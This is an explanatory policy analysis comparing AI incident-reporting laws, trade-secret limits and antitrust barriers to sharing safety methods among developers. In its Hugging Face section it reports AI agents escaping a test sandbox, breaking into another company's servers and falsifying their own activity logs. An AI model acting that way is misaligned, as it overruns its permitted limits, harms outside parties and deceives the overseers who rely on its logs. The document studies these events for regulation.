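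The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice gives signatories two days to send a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A developer that refuses to sign the code still has the duty to report, and must show by other means that it complies.

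| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations | Much the same group | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Closely aligned with California | Serious incidents, including serious harm to one person's health |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
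| Who sees the report | Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it to other officials | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Trade secrets | Redactions in published documents; incident reports exempt from public-records requests | Similar redactions in published documents | Confidentiality rules bind the officials |
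| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The penalties differ more than the deadlines do. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, Europe's maximum fine of 3% would be $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for one violation. Europe also requires developers to report much smaller harms, and its rules cover models trained with a tenth as much computing as California's do.

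The American laws have support from a think tank that generally favours free markets. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

There is no federal equivalent. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the House of Representatives, will lapse when the next Congress begins on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first. A separate bipartisan proposal, the Great American AI Act, is still a discussion draft. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes it as an attempt to make the three states' regime federal. The draft would also override state and local laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten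 Rules* (2026). A December 2025 executive order threatens to withhold federal money from states that regulate AI against the president's wishes. The consultancy KPMG (2026) thinks the state laws could become a national standard in practice if states keep copying one another. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts with the same focus on safety frameworks.

### Reports of failures, descriptions of remedies

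None of these laws compels a company to give a safety method to a competitor.

California's incident reports don't include how the company fixed the problem, and the frameworks that companies publish under its law don't have to include it either. A framework has to describe how the company "approaches" reducing risk. Company A could meet that requirement by writing that it screens requests for help with biological weapons and tests the screen before each release. It could also redact any sentence that would reveal a trade secret. New York and Illinois copied this design.

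Europe comes closer because the AI Office receives a description of a signatory's safety measures. But the confidentiality rules that make companies willing to submit it also prevent the Office from passing it to Company B.

This weakens the argument about rare events, which depends on lessons reaching engineers. California's office will see all the reports, and SB 53 lets it send them to other parts of government but doesn't specifically authorise it to send them to other developers. If Company A reports a failure in January 2027, just after the first annual report appears, rivals may not learn of it until January 2028, and then only from an anonymised summary that omits anything that would compromise a trade secret. A rival with the same weakness could suffer the same failure in the meantime. The office could presumably issue a general warning sooner, but the law doesn't require one.

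The reports may also contain too little detail to learn from. Christopher LaRoche points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026) that the state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation follows or what evidence developers must keep. The company may have deleted its logs by the time an investigator arrives two months later.

Legislators could close some of these gaps without forcing anyone to publish a method. For example, they could let the state warn other developers about a weakness without disclosing the fix. Requiring developers to hand over the methods themselves would be a much bigger step and would invite constitutional claims over trade secrets.

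### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. This was close to the kind of incident SB 53 was written to address. Yet at a legislative hearing on August 10, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services testified that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

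The four triggers show why. Nobody was killed or injured, which rules out the weight-theft and loss-of-control triggers, and there is no sign of damage anywhere near $1 billion. The remaining trigger is deception. An outside investigation by the research nonprofit METR found that the AI agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer to subvert its monitoring. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the text excludes only deception in a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking.

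So the exclusion may not have applied, in which case the answer depends on whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The statute doesn't explain how to judge that. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, thinks it is unclear whether any incident in the past year met the threshold. Someone at the company always makes that judgement first, and has an incentive to find that the threshold was not met.

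Supporters of compulsory reporting predict that, without a mandate, companies will disclose incidents selectively, and recent events fit that prediction. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on July 16. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. Within days of that disclosure, Anthropic and Meta revealed similar escapes. OpenAI had not disclosed a May incident involving a German website that Reuters later tied to it. The companies disclosed some events after one had become public, and outsiders cannot tell how many they left out.

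OpenAI limited the outside investigation. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. A public authority with legal powers wouldn't have to accept such terms.

But the public still learned far more from voluntary disclosure than it would have under SB 53. If the incident had qualified, OpenAI would have sent the state a short confidential statement, and the public would have learned nothing from it before the anonymised report due in 2027. A shorter deadline would not have helped much, because the deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and Hugging Face had shut the attack down days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

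OpenAI's own proposal deals with part of this. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) warned California against rules that impede innovation, asking readers to imagine the Space Race with the state's aerospace industry held back by regulation. A year later it asked the state to strengthen SB 53, as Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents.

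The law would cover only conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That fits the Hugging Face break-in very well, but probably not another incident that OpenAI disclosed the same week, in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. The law also wouldn't cover a model that deceived OpenAI's staff without touching anyone else's computers. Rules written after an accident often fit that accident closely, and the company that had this accident is helping to write the law.

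California is considering broader reporting rules. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, the State of California asked officials to study a new definition of reportable incidents that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Two months later the governor's office published recommendations, in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), to expand incident reporting, require independent testing and let the state order an emergency shutdown. On December 7, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill to put many of these ideas into law. Her summary of the bill, *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), lists a 24-hour reporting deadline for all critical incidents and a one-hour deadline when lives are at imminent risk. The state could also order a developer to disclose information about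 an incident, which would give officials more detail than a four-item form.

### Would companies stop looking for problems?

Critics worry that a duty to report makes it more expensive for companies to find problems, and a company can't report problems it hasn't found. Suppose a company is thinking of hiring a team for $2 million a year to search its systems for dangerous behaviour, and expects the team to find three reportable incidents a year. If each report costs the company $4 million, the duty raises the annual cost of searching from $2 million to $14 million. A manager might then delay hiring the team.

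One reply is to require developers to look for problems as well. SB 53 does this indirectly. A large developer's framework must describe how it assesses its models for dangerous capabilities, and the company can be fined for not following the framework. But because the company writes the framework itself, the threat of a fine gives it a reason to promise less, or to word its promises less clearly. In February 2026 a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI rejected this reading of the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). A direct duty to monitor models, like the one OpenAI has proposed, would be harder to avoid through careful wording.

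The other reply is to make reporting cheaper. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential and sets no penalty for having an incident, only for failing to report one. If confidentiality cut the cost of each report from $4 million to $500,000, the total cost of looking for incidents would fall from $14 million to $3.5 million. Confidentiality probably protects companies from embarrassment better than from legal trouble, because nothing in the statute stops the attorney general from reading a report and opening an investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily, and this has probably made other companies warier of reporting. Still, a company would be in a much worse position if it hid a serious incident and an employee exposed it, and SB 53 makes that exposure more likely.

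The size of this effect is an empirical question, and hospitals and airlines have far more experience of it than AI companies do.

### How many reports can a regulator read?

The Frontier Model Forum worries that under broad reporting duties, serious cases would disappear among minor ones. Mission Local says, for example, that about 700 AI agents joined the summer's attack on Hugging Face, so a law that required one report for each agent's misconduct would have produced about 700 reports of the same event. Developers also run enormous numbers of tests, many of them designed to provoke bad behaviour, so a duty to report every instance of it would overwhelm an office of any size.

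A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every security breach at an AI company.

California's problem so far has been too few reports. Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that none of the frontier companies had met the law's danger thresholds when it passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The law's threshold missed the most widely discussed AI accident of the year, so it is clearly not protecting officials from a flood of reports. The governor's office counts "dozens" of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. If a wider definition would catch roughly that many, one or two competent people could read every report.

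Governments should therefore answer the objection by sorting incidents by severity, as the EU's code does, and asking for one report per event. An office could require immediate notice of harm to people outside the company and accept a quarterly list of escapes that stayed inside it. The Carnegie report treats this sorting as one of the choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Sorting requires staff who can tell an alarming entry from a routine one, and hiring them may be harder than writing the definition.

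### Small companies and unchecked reports

Reporting duties can hurt small companies most, because a start-up has to pay as much for a lawyer as a large company does. The American laws avoid most of this problem by exempting small companies. They apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, which costs so much that very few businesses have done it. The heavier duties and the fines in SB 53 apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

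Engine, which represents start-ups, objects that rules on the largest models also affect the start-ups that build products on them. They do, but the effect is likely to be small. Suppose a developer with $500 million in revenue spends $5 million a year on compliance, which is probably more than a framework, some summaries and an occasional report would cost. If it passed on the whole cost, its prices would rise by 1%.

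The exemption for small companies has its own drawback, because revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up could raise $2 billion and train an extremely capable model before it had anything to sell. It would have to report an incident but would not risk a fine for failing to do so. According to SB 53's own findings, smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future, and further legislation may be needed. AB 1 would instead set the threshold at $100 million a year of spending on frontier research and development, which would cover the start-up.

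Supporters of stronger regulation make a different criticism. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This also undermines the claim that a common duty assures each company its rivals are reporting too. Incident reports are confidential, so a company can't see whether its rivals have sent any, and if nobody checks, it can only guess whether they are reporting honestly.

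The usual answer is independent inspection, which would let Company A trust a report it never sees, provided the inspectors are competent and don't depend on the companies for future business. Illinois will have its annual audits from 2028. California has passed laws to certify independent verification organisations and register AI auditors, but the executive order gives officials until May 2027 to publish the certification criteria. AB 1 would go further by placing state-chosen evaluators inside the large developers.

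## The case for letting companies keep safety advances proprietary

An inspector can confirm that Company A's filter misses only 3 in 100 skilled attacks without telling Company B how to build one. Supporters of proprietary control would accept this kind of inspection, and they can also accept a duty to report serious incidents. They object to a duty to share the remedy, because they expect that companies would then develop fewer remedies, or that attackers and foreign rivals would study the ones they share.

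### Safety as a selling point

Suppose the filter cost $10 million to develop and, if kept secret, earns Company A $20 million from customers who prefer it to rivals' filters. If the law required Company A to share the method with every rival as soon as the filter was finished, the company would lose that $20 million and keep only the few million it saves through a lower chance of an epidemic. A manager who expected this might not spend the $10 million, so rivals wouldn't get the filter either.

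Askell and colleagues set out the conditions for a more hopeful version of the argument, based on the economics of product safety. If companies know how safe their products are, and buyers can find out and care, an unsafe product sells for less or not at all. A company that invests in safety then recovers its investment, and a competitor that wants the same prices has to do its own research. A duty to share would end that competition, because no company could charge extra for a safeguard that its competitors also had.

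This works reasonably well for failures that customers see often. If a chatbot deletes a customer's files every month, buyers will notice within the year. Rare catastrophes are much harder to observe. Suppose Company A's chatbot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an epidemic in any year, and Company B's has twice that chance. After ten years there is a 97% chance that neither has started one, and a hospital choosing between them has learned almost nothing from their records. The hospital would notice refusals of legitimate requests within weeks, which favours the chatbot with the looser filter.

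Even well-informed buyers may not pay for protection that mostly benefits other people. Askell and colleagues cite Microsoft's 2018 call for rules that would make companies invest in reducing the risks of facial recognition. Microsoft presumably wanted such rules because it didn't expect customers to pay for that work on their own.

But these objections apply mostly to hiding test results. A trusted auditor could measure both filters and publish their miss rates, so buyers could compare the products while each company kept its method secret. A company that hopes to profit from being safer should want that comparison, so one that resists it is probably not competing on safety.

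### Secrecy as a defence

Attackers who know how a filter works can get past it with less guesswork. If they had Company A's list of forbidden and permitted topics, for example, they could look for dangerous requests that no entry clearly covers.

Even critics of secrecy such as Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) accept that hiding a system's design may make it harder to attack, provided engineers have also built in the best protections available. Their paper, *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity" And What They Mean for Transparent AI*, compares the dispute over AI with a much older one in computer security about protecting systems by hiding how they work. They object to relying on secrecy. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing about military codes, argued that a secure system must not require secrecy and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. Security engineers still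 work on that assumption.

Hiding a design doesn't remove its flaws, so a company that hides a flawed one is betting that no attacker will find the flaw first. A hidden design also gets no outside criticism. The US standards agency, NIST, picks encryption standards through public competitions in which entrants must publish complete descriptions, so that researchers can try to break the candidates before anyone depends on them.

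Hall and colleagues don't recommend publishing everything immediately, though. The usual practice in security is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the developer privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. They also repeat security expert Bruce Schneier's caveat that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the flaws found.

It is less clear how far this applies to Company A's filter. The design of modern encryption can be public because the secret lies in a short key, which a user can replace in seconds if it is stolen. A trained filter has no such key. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that AI blurs the line between a system's design and its private data. They also say that publishing the measure a system optimises can make the system less useful, a problem for which they know of no good parallel in security. A filter may also be harder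 to repair. A software company can often close a hole with a patch, but retraining a filter may only make an attack less reliable.

The security literature strongly supports letting outside experts attack a safety filter and publishing its general design, but it offers much weaker support for releasing the finished filter. A company that justifies secrecy by the risk of attack has no good reason to refuse vetted testers who agree to keep their findings confidential until it has fixed the flaws.

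### Safety methods that make models more capable

Like training on human feedback, some other safety techniques also improve products. For example, a tool that shows why a model made a mistake helps developers fix any mistake, dangerous or not. If companies had to share such methods, every competitor would benefit, including careless ones.

Suppose a shared method makes each of a rival's releases 20% less likely to cause a disaster, but also lets the rival release 25% more models. The total risk doesn't change, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. If the method let the rival release even more models than that, sharing it would make the public less safe. The company deciding whether to share would have to guess at both percentages.

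Foreign competition strengthens the argument. A legal duty to publish would bind only developers within U.S. jurisdiction, so a foreign company that sells nothing in the United States could read everything American developers had to publish without having to disclose its own advances.

The best reply is that methods differ. A useful test is whether a company would want the method even if it cared nothing about safety. It would want human feedback. It wouldn't want a biological-weapons filter, which costs computing power, annoys some customers and adds nothing to what the model can do, so sharing the filter speeds up nobody. A duty limited to filters and monitoring tools would avoid most of the problem. (Tests are a harder case, since a rival with a good test for a dangerous ability can use it to measure progress towards that ability.)

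Keeping safeguards secret also does little to stop rivals from copying capabilities. A rival can train its own model on the outputs of Company A's model, a technique called distillation, which can copy the model's abilities without its safeguards. Keeping the filter secret then protects much less of Company A's lead and leaves the copy more dangerous than it needed to be.

Companies similarly predicted that innovation would suffer when security researchers pressed them to be more open. Hall and colleagues observe that openness grew anyway and does not appear to have "crippled the industry". This is somewhat reassuring, but nobody knows what the industry would have invented under stricter secrecy, and they admit that development in computer security was never as fast as it is in AI.

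### Files in government hands

A regulator that collects safety methods becomes a target for thieves. Suppose five developers hold one method each, and thieves have a 2% chance per year of breaking into each developer. On average, they steal one method every ten years. If a state office that is equally hard to rob also holds copies of all five methods, a single break-in there takes all five, so the expected number of stolen methods doubles.

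Besides being stolen, reports given to a government can be disclosed legally. Journalists can file public-records requests, lawyers can demand documents in a lawsuit, and other agencies can ask for copies. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but if officials pass one to the legislature or the federal government, SB 53 doesn't require the recipient to keep it secret. A later legislature might also decide to publish reports that an earlier one had promised to keep secret.

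Officials can reduce the risk of leaks by collecting less. California's four-item incident report would be of little use to a thief. Officials who need to examine a method could read it on Company A's premises and take away only their conclusions, much as a tax inspector can check a company's books without keeping them. Without files, though, an office can't easily compare one company's filter with another's two years later. The risk of leaks still justifies limiting what officials copy, but it is a poor reason to stop them from examining methods.

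### Telling the government first

OpenAI and Anthropic recently disclosed security weaknesses without publishing the details. Their joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption based on different mathematics, and plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

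Withholding the details made sense here because the remedy was already public. A bank can switch to the new standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. Company B, however, couldn't repair the split-request gap without first knowing that it exists.

Under this arrangement, outsiders can't judge the danger because they can't see the findings. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) objects that this knowledge is becoming private to two companies and the officials they consult. It also reports that three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, found no immediate and widespread threat on December 2, while the NSA on its own called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both descriptions may be accurate, but they leave readers unsure how worried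 to be.

The secrecy may not last long either. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, and they acknowledge in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". Coordinated disclosure normally ends in publication, but OpenAI and Anthropic gave no publication date. A government also couldn't rely on SB 53 to learn of the next discovery, because none of the law's four triggers covers such a finding.

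### Trade secrets as property

American law limits how far the government can go beyond such voluntary arrangements. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property.

Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data on its pesticides to get permission to sell them. Congress later let the agency publish some of these data and use them when judging competitors' applications. The Supreme Court held that whether this was a taking of Monsanto's property depended on what the government had promised when the company submitted each file. Between 1972 and 1978 the pesticide law guaranteed secrecy for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so breaking that promise could be a taking. After 1978 Monsanto knew the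 new terms and accepted them in exchange for permission to sell. Even for data from the protected years, Monsanto could only claim compensation and couldn't block the disclosure in advance.

Companies did better in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand in order of weight, and allowed the state to publish the lists if doing so could reduce health risks. A federal appeals court struck down the law as an unconstitutional taking. The lead opinion found the claimed health benefit too weak to justify destroying the value of the companies' secret recipes. It also rejected the argument that the companies had agreed to disclosure by choosing to sell cigarettes in the state. The decision doesn't bind courts in California, but lawyers for an AI company would cite it.

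In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) explains that courts usually judge such regulations by weighing the economic damage to the company, the public purpose of the rule, and whether the company could reasonably have expected the information to stay secret when investing in it. Companies can more easily claim trade secrecy for specific working details than for general descriptions, because a competitor can copy the details directly.

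### xAI's challenge to California

The main current test is a dispute over training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of the training data for any system they have offered to Californians since January 2022. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the data's sources or owners, its size, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and how the developer cleaned it. Unlike SB 53, the law has no exception for trade secrets.

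In December 2025, xAI sued to block California's AI training data law, arguing that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets. But xAI had mostly described AI companies in general and hadn't claimed that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive, so the court couldn't identify a secret that the law would destroy.

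xAI can fix that problem by returning with specifics. Hattingh doubts they would help much if the law requires no more than what OpenAI and Anthropic have already published. A developer can disclose that it filters its data without disclosing the filtering rule.

xAI came closer with its claim that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that it would win, though not a likelihood, as Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, record. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, meaning roughly information that helps customers decide about a product. California must therefore show that its rule directly advances a substantial public interest and demands no more than necessary, and the judge thought the evidence on that last point was still thin. On appeal, xAI has argued that "consumer curiosity" isn't a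 sufficient interest, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026).

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit supporting California in the appeal, likens the summary to an ingredient label and points out that the law doesn't demand datasets, algorithms or source code. The comparison is a little awkward because Massachusetts lost a case about tobacco ingredient lists, though it had wanted the full list for every brand, and California is asking for something closer to a general description of the contents.

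The appeals court heard the case on November 18, and one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), so the March ruling stands and developers must still publish their summaries. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for xAI while the lawsuit continues, and even a win for xAI wouldn't settle the constitutional questions.

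### Which disclosures the cases threaten

These cases suggest roughly the following limits for Company A's filter. No court has ruled on a safety filter, so the entries are predictions.

| What the law demands | Publication | Confidential report to a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| That the filter exists | Safe | Safe |
| Its error rates | Probably safe | Safe |
| Known failures | Uncertain, and dangerous before repair | Probably safe |
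| How Company A built it | A summary is probably safe; working instructions are at risk | Probably safe while officials keep it secret |
| Training data and code | At high risk without compensation | Less secure, but much safer than publication |

Company A would struggle to show that publishing its error rates destroys a trade secret, because they give a rival a target but very little help in reaching it. But a rival could use the full method immediately, and Company A could show a judge exactly what it had lost, which xAI has so far failed to do.

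The confidential column depends on officials keeping their promise of secrecy. Under *Monsanto*, that promise strengthens the company's claim if the government later breaks it, so a legislature that wanted to publish old files might have to pay the company for them. This protects Company A against a change of policy, but not against theft.

Existing safety laws mostly stay within these limits. Hattingh expects SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act to be more secure than AB 2013 because they aim to prevent mass deaths and billion-dollar damage and let companies withhold trade secrets. A law that compelled companies to share their methods would have the same aim but wouldn't let them withhold trade secrets, so it would be less secure. It would be more secure if it applied only to methods developed after it passed, since a company that invests knowing it will have to share can't easily claim to have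 expected secrecy. Hattingh thinks legislators have an unusual opportunity now, while the industry is too new to have settled expectations.

A government could also pay the company for its method. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation for a taking, and in *Monsanto* the Court accepted that letting competitors use a company's data could serve a public purpose. In the running example, Company A's secret is worth $20 million, and sharing it would save the public and the four rivals $120 million. If the government bought the secret at its full value, everyone else would be $100 million better off, and Company A would still have a reason to build the next filter.

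Paying a company for its secret wouldn't defeat a free-speech claim, because a court that upheld the claim could still block publication. Setting a fair price is a more ordinary difficulty, because Company A knows far better than any official what its secret is worth and has every reason to ask the state for an inflated sum, such as $60 million.

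## The case for voluntary exchange with antitrust protection

If Company A swaps its filter for a rival's best safety method, no official has to work out what either is worth. Both companies agree to the swap, so it avoids the constitutional problems of compulsory sharing, and neither method reaches attackers unless somebody leaks it. Supporters of voluntary exchange believe AI companies would make more of these swaps if they feared antitrust law less.

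Fear of antitrust liability can explain only some of the industry's secrecy. The relevant antitrust rule applies to agreements, and a developer that publishes a paper on its own hasn't made one. The fear matters when engineers from competing companies privately discuss unpublished work.

### What the forum's members exchange

In March 2025 all the members of the FMF signed an agreement to exchange information about the dangers of frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

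- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or training data that someone has tampered with;
- threats, meaning attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and how they work;
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with weapons or acting autonomously.

Sharing is voluntary and open only to members. The forum spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers.

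None of the three categories is a safety method. Company A could use the agreement to warn the others about the split-request gap, but the text doesn't mention explaining how to build a filter. In practice, the members may have gone a little further, since some of their reported work sounds like remedies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that they exchanged "jailbreak repositories" and "enhanced safety protocols". They also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful ends.

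Outsiders can't check how much any of this achieved. The update doesn't give the number of exchanges, name the contributors or describe any safeguard that a member changed because of what it learned. One company might have sent 200 jailbreaks and the other five none. The forum has a good reason to keep the jailbreaks secret, but it could publish the number of warnings and how long fixes typically took without helping attackers.

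### Talking about distillation

Chris Meserole, the forum's executive director, raised the legal problem with Congress in June 2026. In his written statement, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he asked for clear guidance on which security information companies can share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. He did not endorse any bill, because the forum has a policy against lobbying.

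Meserole also told lawmakers that antitrust concerns had made the forum's members cautious even about discussing ways to spot distillation, and had kept them from discussing countermeasures at all. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which quotes him, makes the fullest case for a legal exemption. (Its writers developed a similar proposal and advised the sponsors of the bill now in Congress.)

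Foreign developers have distilled American models on a large scale. According to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for many of the accounts to pass for busy customers. Each developer sees only the accounts on its own service, but it could find a campaign's accounts sooner if rivals shared the network addresses and question patterns they had linked to that campaign.

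Distillation is a good test of whether antitrust law is the obstacle to sharing. Copying models this way threatens every leading developer's business, so they would all gain from stopping it, and none would give up much of an advantage by helping. If they still haven't discussed countermeasures through their own forum, fear of antitrust liability is a more likely explanation than rivalry. This reasoning doesn't apply to Company A's filter, because the company has a $20 million incentive to keep it private even if its lawyers approve sharing it.

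### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts apply one of two standards. They treat naked restrictions on competition, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as automatically illegal ("illegal per se"), whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

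Courts would normally judge exchanges of safety information under the rule of reason, and would probably allow most of them. If Company A tells its rivals about the split-request gap, their products improve and prices don't rise. The risk is that the engineers might also mention details such as a release date or a planned price, because companies that know each other's plans can stop competing without signing anything.

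An agreement to postpone releases is legally much riskier. Felstead considers a scheme in which developers notify each other when a model fails a safety test and all pause until they have fixed the problem. He thinks this could be the most useful safety measure available, but a court could easily see it as a restriction on output, which is one of the main things the Sherman Act was meant to prevent.

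Such an agreement may be illegal even if the companies have good motives. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to discuss fees with a customer until the customer had chosen an engineer. It argued that competition on price would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence because, under the rule of reason, companies can argue that an agreement helps competition but not that competition itself is dangerous.

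Five AI companies that delayed their models because racing is unsafe would make nearly the same argument as the engineers. Company A would have a stronger argument if it shared its filter, because it could say that customers have five safe chatbots to choose from instead of one.

Companies had some official guidance on such questions until December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors, saying that they relied on outdated policy. The largest AI developers probably lost less than most companies, because the guidelines' general safety zone covered only groups with no more than 20% of a market, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together presumably have far more than that. Still, the guidelines had helped lawyers predict how the agencies would reason. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against the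 withdrawal, now chairs the FTC, and the agencies have asked for public comments on a replacement.

A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, but Just Security points out that an answer often takes months. An engineer who finds a dangerous jailbreak needs to warn other developers within days. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees rule-of-reason treatment for qualifying joint research and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, and it works better for formal contracts than for quick calls between researchers.

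### What the fear costs

In the earlier example, each of five companies holds one safety method, and each gains $5 million if they all share. Suppose their lawyers estimate a 5% chance that a private swap will lead to a lawsuit costing each company $200 million. The expected legal cost is $10 million, so each company would expect to lose $5 million by taking part, and the swap doesn't happen. A law that cut the chance of a lawsuit to 1% would reduce the expected cost to $2 million and leave each company $3 million ahead on average.

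Antitrust protection would remove one obstacle to a bargain, but each company would still do best by withholding its methods. To solve this collective action problem, the group would need a contract, or an intermediary that releases the methods only once all five companies have submitted theirs.

### The bill, step by step

The main proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105), which Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026. The House has a companion bill. S. 5105 covers six risks:

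1. China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an organisation that one of them controls, steals, distils, develops or deploys AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
2. AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, with a likely significant effect on security or public health and safety.
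4. AI substantially reduces people's ability to monitor it, control it or shut it down.
5. AI improves its own or another system's capabilities in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the outcomes above.
6. AI is open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

The bill would let companies exchange information about these risks without violating antitrust law. They could also give each other "assistance", which includes software, hardware, data and staff. They would have to act in good faith and only to protect against a covered risk, although the bill would allow an "insubstantial" amount of other purposes. A company that receives help would have to use it for security and set up reasonable internal controls to limit any other use.

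Companies could also agree to delay or limit the training, release or use of AI, if their only purpose was to reduce a covered risk. They would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction, but they wouldn't have to wait for an answer. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay. The department would have to keep the notice from the public, so customers might never learn why a model was late.

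If somebody sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only for the purpose the bill allows. This is an affirmative defence. It doesn't prevent a lawsuit, so a company might have to hand over documents and pay lawyers for a year or two before a judge accepted it. The example above may therefore be optimistic in assuming that the risk falls from 5% to 1%.

The attorney general could also ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law. The exemption wouldn't protect companies if they failed to prove their purpose, or if the attorney general showed that their actions were reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall, for instance because a joint delay let a more careless developer take the lead.

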